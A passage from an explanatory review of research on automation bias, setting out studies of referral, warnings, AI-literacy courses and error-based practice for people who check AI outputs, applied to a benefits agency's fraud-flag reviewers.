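However, the same drop appeared among participants who never saw the model's predictions and so could not have been noticing its mistakes. Their judgements differed more from the model's on those cases. In most of the groups that had some help from the model, people also agreed less with its correct predictions when the case was unfamiliar, so part of the change was general disagreement with the model.

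People who saw the predictions showed no comparable drop on the biographies. People with the model's help did not do significantly better than the model alone in any of the three sets. Some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They found the model's help more useful in the defendant tasks, but it did not make them more accurate.

Professionals can miss the warning too. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, management consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the 2023 experiment, would tend to get it wrong.

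Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% were right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. With about 120 people in each AI group, the difference between those two groups falls just short of statistical significance on a simple test, so the instruction may have done no harm. But nothing suggests that it helped people recognise a task the AI could not do.

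The third group's answers also scored highest for coherence, averaging 7.33 against 5.86 for people without AI. This complicates referral, because the next reader has less reason to question a wrong decision when its justification is fluent. Current models would probably fail on different tasks from the one in this experiment, so reviewers cannot rely on an old list of what AI does badly.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that drew diagrams, and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on easier or harder ones. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easier diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on harder ones.

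An officer may dismiss a flag raised because the system misread a plain payslip, although the error could mean that the system cannot handle that employer's documents at all.

It is probably safer not to rely entirely on officers to recognise unusual cases. The software supplier should know which kinds of claim were rare in its training data, and the agency can use that knowledge to list features that require referral, such as income from tips, wages from abroad or a share of a fishing catch. Officers would then check the file for these features instead of judging whether a case feels unusual. The list would miss oddities that nobody foresaw, but officers could be taught to recognise more of the cases that now depend on judgement.

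### Training nurses to call for help

Hospitals have tried something similar with patients whose condition is getting worse. An early-warning chart turns measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure into scores. The nurse should call someone more senior when a score reaches a set number, which gives the nurse a clear limit for referral.

Kyriacos, Jelsma and colleagues (2015), in *Early warning scoring systems versus standard observations charts for wards*, tested such a chart in a Cape Town hospital. They randomly assigned three surgical wards to receive the chart and a two-hour training session, while three others carried on as usual. They then checked the records of 57 patients from each group of wards.

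The trained nurses' knowledge improved, and they wrote more down. They recorded the breathing rate of 27 patients, compared with 2 on the other wards. But the records showed a call for help or another response for only 7 patients on the trained wards and 2 on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the nurses added up the total score, although they had been taught to, and 21 of the 57 new charts were blank.

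The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile increase in calls. Kyriacos and colleagues chose its size to detect a difference in the recording of breathing rates, which is much easier to change.

A second trial, reported in *Testing effectiveness of the revised Cape Town modified early warning and SBAR* (Kyriacos, Burger and Jordan, 2019), added practice exercises. Nurses filled in charts for imaginary patients and then acted out the call to a doctor, using a standard script for reporting the problem. Hospital managers cut the training from the eight hours the researchers had planned to two.

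Over the following month, nurses at the trained hospital called for help for 2 of 45 patients with abnormal signs, while nurses at the comparison hospital did so for 11 of 81. The difference was again not statistically significant, and because each group had only one hospital, it might reflect the hospitals rather than the training. Nurses at the trained hospital recorded several signs more often, but they used the script only twice that month.

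In both trials, trained nurses kept fuller records without a clear increase in calls for help, and in the first their knowledge also improved. This doesn't show that training prevents nurses from calling, but an agency that tested only its officers' knowledge of the referral policy could be measuring the wrong thing. Kyriacos and colleagues also cite a more encouraging review, in which 11 of 20 studies found a significant improvement. But the improvements ranged from knowledge to the use of emergency teams and patients' outcomes, and only some of these show that nurses called for help when they should have.

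*Prioritising Responses Of Nurses To deteriorating patient Observations (PRONTO) protocol* describes a planned trial that uses a better measure. Its main outcome is whether nurses on wards in four Australian hospitals escalate care as hospital policy requires. A benefits agency could similarly count how many of the claims that should have gone to an investigator actually did.

The nurses in the Cape Town trials had to notice that a patient was getting worse, and the people sorting photographs in the delegation experiments had to notice that they did not know the answer. Neither set of studies tested whether people recognise the limits of their own authority. An officer may know that a payslip is forged and still have to recognise that she is not authorised to act on it. Rehearsing referrals is a plausible way to teach people to recognise those limits, but whether training improves this skill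 is an open question.

### What happens when the hard cases reach people

If people judge their own limits badly, the system could choose the cases instead. Many AI systems can give a confidence score with each answer, so an agency could accept the answers with high scores and send the rest to staff. Two studies of this arrangement reached quite different results.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI's confidence to decide which fact-checks to refer to people. The AI judged whether 1,918 sentences written by another AI were accurate, and it was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They then sent the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence to online workers, had several workers judge each one, and used the majority's answer.

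The AI was right on 60.5% of those 280 sentences and the workers on 71.3%, although the workers were less accurate than the AI overall. Replacing the AI's answers on those sentences with the workers' raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers picked a cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on a wider range of work, including science questions, long documents and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They recruited over 420 online workers and used GPT-5-mini. Sending uncertain items to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from none.

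Human review could in principle have gained more, since people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items. But the AI's confidence score did not identify those items, because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, the score was no better than chance.

The referral rule helps explain why the results differ. A low confidence score suggests that the AI may be wrong (a high *q*), but it doesn't show whether the person who receives the case will do better (a low *s*). In the fact-checking study, a single worker without help averaged 69.3% on the uncertain sentences, about 9 points better than the AI. If an error costs £2,000, referring one such case would be worth about £176, well above the £60 cost of a referral.

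In Xu and colleagues' study, people working without help answered 28.4% of the least confident items correctly, while the AI answered 37.7% correctly. Sending those items to people would have made the results worse even if it had cost nothing. Both groups of workers were members of the public, and some of the questions were meant for specialists, so a trained investigator could well do better on her own subject. An agency would need to test that on cases whose correct answers it knows.

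The recipient's accuracy also depends on how much of the AI's work they see. When the fact-checkers saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did better than workers without help on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but worse on those it had got wrong. When they saw only its search results and quotations from its sources, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. With this help and several people again voting on each sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

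Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the uncertain questions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

This suggests that a benefits officer should send the investigator the payslips and the employer's letters, but hold back the system's recommendation until the investigator has formed her own view. It would be sensible to hold back the officer's opinion too, although neither study tested that.

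The best way to present a case may change as staff improve. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, the workers' accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending them the uncertain sentences still produced more accurate results than using the AI alone, but the search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on those sentences than working without help.

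## Teaching reviewers about AI errors through courses and warnings

A reviewer who keeps a case instead of referring it has to catch the system's errors herself. The easiest way to prepare her is to tell her, in a course or in a sentence on the screen, that the system makes mistakes and why people miss them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, considers it essential that clinicians who will work with AI understand why people miss these mistakes.

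Researchers can test whether the teaching works by teaching one group and not another, planting errors in the system's output, and comparing how many each group catches. Two recent trials in Pakistan involved a full-length course, but neither had an untrained group, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a test that a team at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases). They could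 use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

The researchers randomly chose half the doctors to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

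Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with altered recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with altered advice. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

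If scores fell only on the three altered vignettes, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Automation bias probably doesn't account for all of that loss, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same vignettes. A doctor who recognised the bad advice and ignored it still had to work out the diagnosis without correct advice. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the loss came from following errors and how much from lacking correct advice.

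The trial shows that doctors who have taken such a course can still be misled. It cannot show how the course affected them, because there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. The published result would be the same whether the course halved the damage (if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall), made no difference (if they would have lost 14) or did harm (if they would have lost only 8).

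Measuring the effect of the course would take four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either error-free or altered advice. According to the study's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the team instead aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias among doctors.

The 14-point loss among trained doctors does not show that training failed, since the loss might have been larger without the course. Some readers have still treated the trial as a test of training. In the newsletter AI-Rx, Patel concludes from it: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." The trial does not establish a neurobiological cause either, because it measured diagnoses and not brain activity.

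Readers could make the opposite mistake with the same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. It enrolled 60 doctors with similar training, 58 of whom finished. The researchers randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with a language model. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

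Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows only that the model helped trained doctors. Untrained doctors might have gained just as much. The result therefore does not establish the "critical need for AI education" claimed in the abstract.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in another country, in which 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without one. Doctors in Pakistan gained much more, but comparing the two trials does not show that the course was the reason. The physicians in the 2024 trial had far less room to improve, because they scored 74% without AI, against 43% in Pakistan. They also had 60 minutes, compared with 75 in Pakistan.

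*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) nonetheless cites recent work as suggesting that doctors may gain more from a language model when they also have AI-literacy training.

In the earlier Lahore trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so even after 20 hours of training the doctors left much of its good advice unused. They may have rejected it or asked the wrong questions. But LUMS reports that the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual factors. A course should therefore teach reviewers when to accept an output as well as when to doubt it.

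### Naming the two errors

Skitka's research group tried a much shorter lesson in the 1990s and did vary who received it. In this second study, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the laboratory flight simulation with the joystick, gauges and map. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. All the students heard that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

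Skitka then told one group that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments, and a second group that they must. The third group also had to check, but Skitka first told them that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. Skitka also explained to them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

Students told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations. Those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Students who had learned about the two errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Naming the errors reduced the share of wrong recommendations followed from 64% to 43%.

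It made no significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole study. Students could catch an event that the aid missed only if they kept scanning the instruments unprompted. Skitka had told the third group to do this, but knowing they should scan was evidently not enough to make them do it while they were also steering.

The equivalent lesson might lead a benefits officer to open the payslips when the system flags a claim. It would probably be less help in noticing that the agency has been using the claimant's old address.

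The study also tested two measures that are common in offices, and neither reduced errors. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. Half the crews had a second person, who was told to help monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. An agency that adds a reminder to every flag, or asks a busy colleague to watch the screen too, may not improve its reviewers' work.

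It isn't clear why describing the errors to students worked better than ordering them to check. The description may have shown them what their own mistake would look like, while "you must verify" only told them to be careful. Students who had just heard a talk about over-reliance may also have guessed what the experiment was about. They saw the wrong recommendations in the same session, so the study doesn't show how long the effect would last.

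### A warning that led to more checking

Of these experiments, the one most like a caseworker's job was about hiring. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to imagine that they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

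The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. The opening screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open an applicant's profile to find an error.

A control group read basic instructions. A second group also read how the AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

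The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened about 15 detailed profile pages, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. But only four of the 18 measures of checking across the two tasks differed significantly, and three of those concerned the chatbot conversations, which covered personality and did not reveal the planted errors.

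The warned group did not choose significantly better applicants than the control group. It averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. These scores left little room for improvement, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a benefit.

The warned group rated the quality of their own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 in the control group. The higher rating came without a fall in errors, but it may not reflect confidence alone. Two of the scale's four questions asked whether participants had picked the most suitable applicants. The other two asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, and people who had opened more pages could honestly rate themselves higher on those.

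Kupfer and colleagues conclude that warnings are important for improving decision quality. Their evidence is that people who checked more also tended to choose better applicants, but this may only be because careful people do both. If a warning made a random half of an office check more, their decisions might not improve, particularly if they checked the wrong things.

The reminder about legal responsibility did not significantly change checking or choices, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest the control group may already have expected the researchers to judge their performance.

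An agency that surveyed its staff after such a warning would have seen encouraging results. Research on AI literacy often relies on similar surveys. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, for instance, describes a year-long study that assessed the AI literacy and critical thinking of 372 medical students from their own survey answers. Such answers don't measure how many wrong AI outputs a student would catch.

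### The same warning with two different results

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments in which the right answer was visible. Participants played doctors looking for an imaginary disease. Each picture of a tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient was ill. Participants practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not learn the rule.

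Participants then classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation above each picture. The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on 10. It misclassified every sample with 40% dark cells in the first experiment, and every sample with 60% in the other two. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to make the same errors.

In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 online participants read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that it can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this comparison with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without AI throughout. The table gives the average share of errors on the kind of sample that the AI misjudged.

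| Experiment and group | Errors while the AI gave wrong advice | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, no AI at any point | 4% (no advice given) | 6% |

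In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was "20% wrong" made less than half as many errors as those who read nothing. This difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when the uninformed students were relying on the AI more and more. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. Average errors were lower with that wording, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

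The students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated it best afterwards. They put its error rate at 22%, when it was 17%, while the "20% wrong" group guessed 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. Yet the students who read nothing followed the AI's wrong advice the most. They could not use their estimate of the error rate to identify which samples the AI had got wrong.

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment. In the third, which used almost the same procedure, the same warning reduced them only from 35% to 32%, which was not significant. The average reduction across the two experiments, weighted by size, is about 8 percentage points, but the results differ too much for that number to be reliable.

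Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment at least stopped people from carrying the AI's bias into their own later decisions. Once the AI was turned off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and the warned group did not. However, showing an effect of the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

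Participants without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples, so the task was well within their ability. Those who used the AI and had been warned still misclassified 32% of the same pictures. Some of them must have trusted the label shown above the picture more than the picture itself.

An officer's files are less clear than a picture of coloured cells, and her decisions have real consequences. A fraud detector could still fail in a similar way, for example by flagging every claimant whose employer enters wages twice. None of the warnings identified which samples the AI got wrong. Telling people about the pattern might have helped them more than telling them the overall error rate, but the experiments did not test this.

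### Whether warnings make people reject good advice

A warning could also make reviewers suspicious of every recommendation, as the stern course did in the hypothetical month of 200 flags. If a milder lesson raised the officer's catch rate from 36% to 57%, the improvement Skitka's students showed on wrong recommendations, she would correct about 8 more of the 40 wrong flags. Wrongly overriding 8 more of the 160 correct flags would cancel that gain.

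Skitka's analysis of the crew study covers only the aid's missed events and wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether students who had learned about the two errors also began to reject correct recommendations.

Vicente and Matute checked whether warnings make people do worse when the AI is right. In their first experiment, people who had read about the AI's accuracy made no more errors than the others on samples where its advice was correct. The third experiment was a better test, because it included a kind of sample that the AI always judged correctly but people found fairly hard. People working alone got 13% of these samples wrong. With the AI, unwarned participants got 3% wrong and warned participants got 5% wrong, so the warned group kept most of the benefit.

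This is reassuring, but the participants could check every recommendation by looking at the picture. An officer with a thin or contradictory file often can't tell whether a flag is right, and a warning may then make her more likely to reject it. Vicente and Matute describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which people who read that an AI was 80% accurate, or that it had a 20% error rate, trusted it less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who read nothing about its performance. If reviewers accept fewer outputs, whether correct or incorrect, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate will both rise.

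Reviewers may not notice when AI makes their judgments worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The 65 who became more accurate and the 26 who became less accurate both rated the AI's influence on them higher than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

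### Can instruction prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey write in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated. Skitka's best-instructed students still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, and warned participants in the third tissue experiment made eight times as many errors as people without AI.

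Long professional training does not eliminate it either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Experience gave some protection. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

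Teaching reviewers about AI errors has reduced their mistakes in some studies but not in others. Skitka's short explanation reduced commission errors by a third, and the general warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment reduced errors by over 40%. However, the same tissue warning did little when repeated, and the hiring warning did not improve choices. Vicente and Matute also cite a study by Vered and colleagues in which people who had read about an AI's limitations kept following its incorrect advice. In the consulting experiment, the group instructed in using GPT-4 did no better than the group without that instruction.

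Instruction seems able to reduce commission errors when the contrary evidence is easy to see and people know what to look for. In Skitka's study and the tissue experiments, people could spot a wrong recommendation with one look at the screen. They had to search more in the hiring dashboard and the consultants' interview notes. This pattern comes from a handful of quite different studies, so it may not hold up.

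Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism seems better founded for omission errors. They argue that limited attention causes these errors. If so, a warning can direct people's attention but doesn't increase it. Skitka's lesson also left omission errors unchanged.

Their claim also groups instructions with training, which can include much more than a talk. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who had encountered a system's errors during practice checked it more carefully afterwards.

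### What a short course should contain

None of these experiments compared courses of different lengths. The most successful lessons took minutes, and no evidence shows that 20 hours would have helped people catch more errors. The Lahore course also taught doctors to write prompts, which is useful with a chatbot but irrelevant to an officer whose system produces flags automatically.

A course for the benefits officer should begin by naming the two errors and showing each in a claim that her own agency got wrong. Skitka's results suggest that this will work better than telling her to verify everything. The course should then give her the system's error rate and tell her where errors tend to occur. A hypothetical agency might write: "About one flag in five is wrong. Most of the wrong ones come from employers who enter a month's wages twice, so compare the payslip dates before you confirm."

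From that wording, the officer knows which document to open. The warned participants in the hiring experiment were told only to check all the relevant information, and they did some of their extra reading where they could not have found an error. An agency can write more specific advice by reviewing flags it later reversed and noting what in the file would have exposed the mistake. It will need to update the advice when the software changes.

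She should also learn to form her own view of the file before reading the recommendation, where the software allows it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. This evidence is about the order in which people see things, not about teaching them to follow a particular order, so an agency would do better to have the software hide the recommendation until the officer has entered her view.

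Omission errors need a different approach, because telling people to keep looking did not work. The course could give the officer a short written routine for every file, such as confirming the address, household and rent before she closes it, whatever the system flagged. This would at least prompt her to check when the system doesn't, although none of these experiments tested such a routine.

The course should also include examples of correct flags, including some that look wrong at first. An officer who sees only the system's failures may come to expect one in every file. For example, the trainer could show a claim in which two payslips seem to cover the same month, but the second records a back payment the claimant had not declared. The officer would have to explain what distinguishes the back payment from a double entry before confirming the flag.

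## Practising on cases where the system is wrong

When officers practise on cases where the system is wrong, they have to find the errors themselves, such as a wage entered twice, and afterwards they learn which ones they missed. In a course, the trainer shows them errors that someone else has already found. Practice takes more preparation than a course because the agency has to assemble files whose right answers it knows.

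*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes two feedback loops that give a reason to expect practice to work where a warning fails. Correct outputs gradually increase trust and reduce checking, while a failure has the opposite and much stronger effect.

A warning does little to change either loop. The officer may have heard that one flag in five is wrong, but if she skips the payslips and hears of no trouble that week, she will come to believe that skipping them is safe. Practice lets her find out that it is unsafe before a claimant is harmed.

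### Students who had met a failure and students who had only heard of one

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the most direct comparison of warnings with practice, a laboratory experiment in Berlin with 24 engineering students. The researchers excluded one student for not following the set procedure.

The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. It kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to note one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

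In a four-hour first session, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. In the second session, they learned to use the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half the students, but for the other half it gave no alarm for two of them. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

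The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid dealt correctly with 11 of them. It missed the tenth and thirteenth, and detected the last but misdiagnosed it.

| Failure of the aid in the test | Warned only | Warned and practised |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18.2% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 22.2% overlooked it | 18.2% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

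The practised students were much better at noticing the first fault that the aid missed. They had also been looking more. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid showed nothing wrong, they called up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the warned group. Skitka's lesson on the two kinds of error had left omission errors unchanged, so it matters that practice reduced them here. (The practised students also had feedback on their performance, which may account for part of the benefit.)

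Practice made no difference to commission errors. The aid had missed faults during training but had never misdiagnosed one, and the students who had practised checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Just before the wrong diagnosis appeared in the test, everyone had also worked through two faults the aid had missed, yet 17 of the 23 accepted the diagnosis.

The students seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate tools and lost trust only in the one that had failed. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable in principle, because trust should match each function's reliability. It becomes a problem when a function has faults that the user hasn't seen yet. An officer who has practised on files where the system missed an underpayment may still accept the next wage flag it raises without checking it.

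On the first nine faults, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, while those who later followed it had checked 49%. Training that made the second group check more readings might have protected them, but practising on missed alarms didn't change how much students checked.

### Learning from the first live failure

By the second missed fault, the warned group had nearly caught up with the practised group. They had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the practised group had from two in training. An agency might conclude that it can skip the practice and let its officers learn on the job.

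In the test, though, that lesson came only after four-fifths of the warned group had overlooked a fault. In a benefits office, each such oversight could leave someone unable to pay their rent. The spacecraft's failures were also fairly obvious. An untreated leak drives the oxygen or pressure steadily further out of range, so a student who missed the start of it would probably notice eventually. But a benefits officer who closes a claimant's file without spotting the old address may never learn of the mistake, and she will count the case as one more in which the system worked.

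A reviewer can learn from the system's errors in live cases only if someone tells her about them. Errors planted in an exercise have an advantage because the trainer already knows where they are.

### Practising on wrong diagnoses

The same laboratory also tried the opposite arrangement in work published in 2006 and 2008. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave students wrong diagnoses during training and compared them with students who had only been told that failures might occur. According to Bahner and colleagues, the 2006 results showed that students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. The effect was again limited to the function that had failed, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

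Another experiment with a simulated control process had a longer gap of a week between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours. The automation worked perfectly for some of them, misdiagnosed faults for others and missed faults for the rest. They all then faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the automation's wrong diagnoses, which fits the Berlin results. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

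The students in Skitka's experiment likewise made more errors when the system gave a wrong recommendation than when it gave none. An agency with time to practise only one type of failure might reasonably choose wrong recommendations. But a missed fault in these experiments soon disturbed the readings, whereas an omission in a claimant's file can go unseen for years, so the results may understate how serious omission errors are in casework.

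*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the larger test of practice on wrong diagnoses. Eighty-eight engineering students took part over three days, first learning to diagnose faults by hand and passing a test before they could continue. The aid in this version was more powerful, because it carried out the whole repair once a student confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and told them to always check a diagnosis before confirming it.

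The aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half the students. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The researchers had told them that the session would last five half-hour blocks, whatever its real length, so that nobody could guess when it would end. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
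|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students without an earlier failure, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had met one. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The single earlier failure that made students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis happened in the session itself, not in a training exercise, but it was of the same type as the later one.

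Manzey had also co-written *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that cast doubt on whether training could prevent automation bias, but most trainers would consider a reduction from nine errors to two worthwhile.

### Trust came back but the checking continued

The students also rated their trust in the aid, over two hours in the longer sessions. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the single failure, and even then the ratings stayed below those of students who had seen no failure.

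Students who had experienced the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted for the whole session, even as their trust recovered. They did not take measurably longer over each diagnosis.

This suggests that practising on the system's failures need not leave staff suspicious of it. A reviewer can regain a good opinion of the system and still open the payslips. A survey of trust is therefore a poor way to find out whether the practice worked. A manager who saw trust return to its old level after a month might conclude that the training had worn off, even though the officers were still checking.

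However, Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years in real workplaces, and that it is hard to say how compressing them into a few hours changed their size. Two hours is also too short to show whether reviewers keep the habit over months.

### People who checked everything and still followed the aid

Some students did every check that could be expected of them and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the experiment with missed alarms, these students made up about one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

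Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment with 56 students before the one with 88. Eighteen students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of these had looked at every reading they needed to check it. The students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis. Those who had looked at all the needed readings but missed the error spent no longer on them than when the aid was right.

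In the larger experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers asked the student what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. The last one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

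Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much too low, but it would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have looked at the number without taking it in, or taken it in and then remembered it as the diagnosis implied. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

The four students don't fit neatly into either weak or strong automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define them, because they consulted the contrary evidence but could not report it correctly. An officer like them would open the payslips, as her course had told her to, and learn nothing from them, yet she would look like a careful reviewer in the system's log.

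A trainer can look for this during practice by asking an officer what the payslips showed before revealing the correct answer. An officer who opened them but cannot say which months they covered could practise noting the dates before looking at the flag again.

### Teaching reviewers where a system is weak

A real system usually does worse on some kinds of case than on others, whereas the failures in Berlin followed no pattern. If a trainer knows which kinds those are, practice can teach the officer where to be careful and where she can rely on the system.

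In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) worked out how to choose the cases for such practice. They assume that people decide whether to rely on an AI by recalling similar cases, so each practice case teaches a lesson about cases like it. When a new case is similar enough to one or more practice cases, the person does what those cases taught her, giving more weight to the most similar ones. Otherwise, she goes back to her old habit.

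Each candidate case gets the label "rely on the AI" or "decide yourself", depending on whether the AI or the person tends to do better on it. A program then tries each case with regions of different sizes and picks the case and region size that would remove the most errors. It adds that case to the practice set and repeats until the set is full.

Choosing cases one at a time won't always produce the best set, but it can't do too badly. Let *L*(none) be the expected number of errors without practice, *L*(best) the number after the best possible practice set, and *L*(chosen) the number after the set that the program picks. Then

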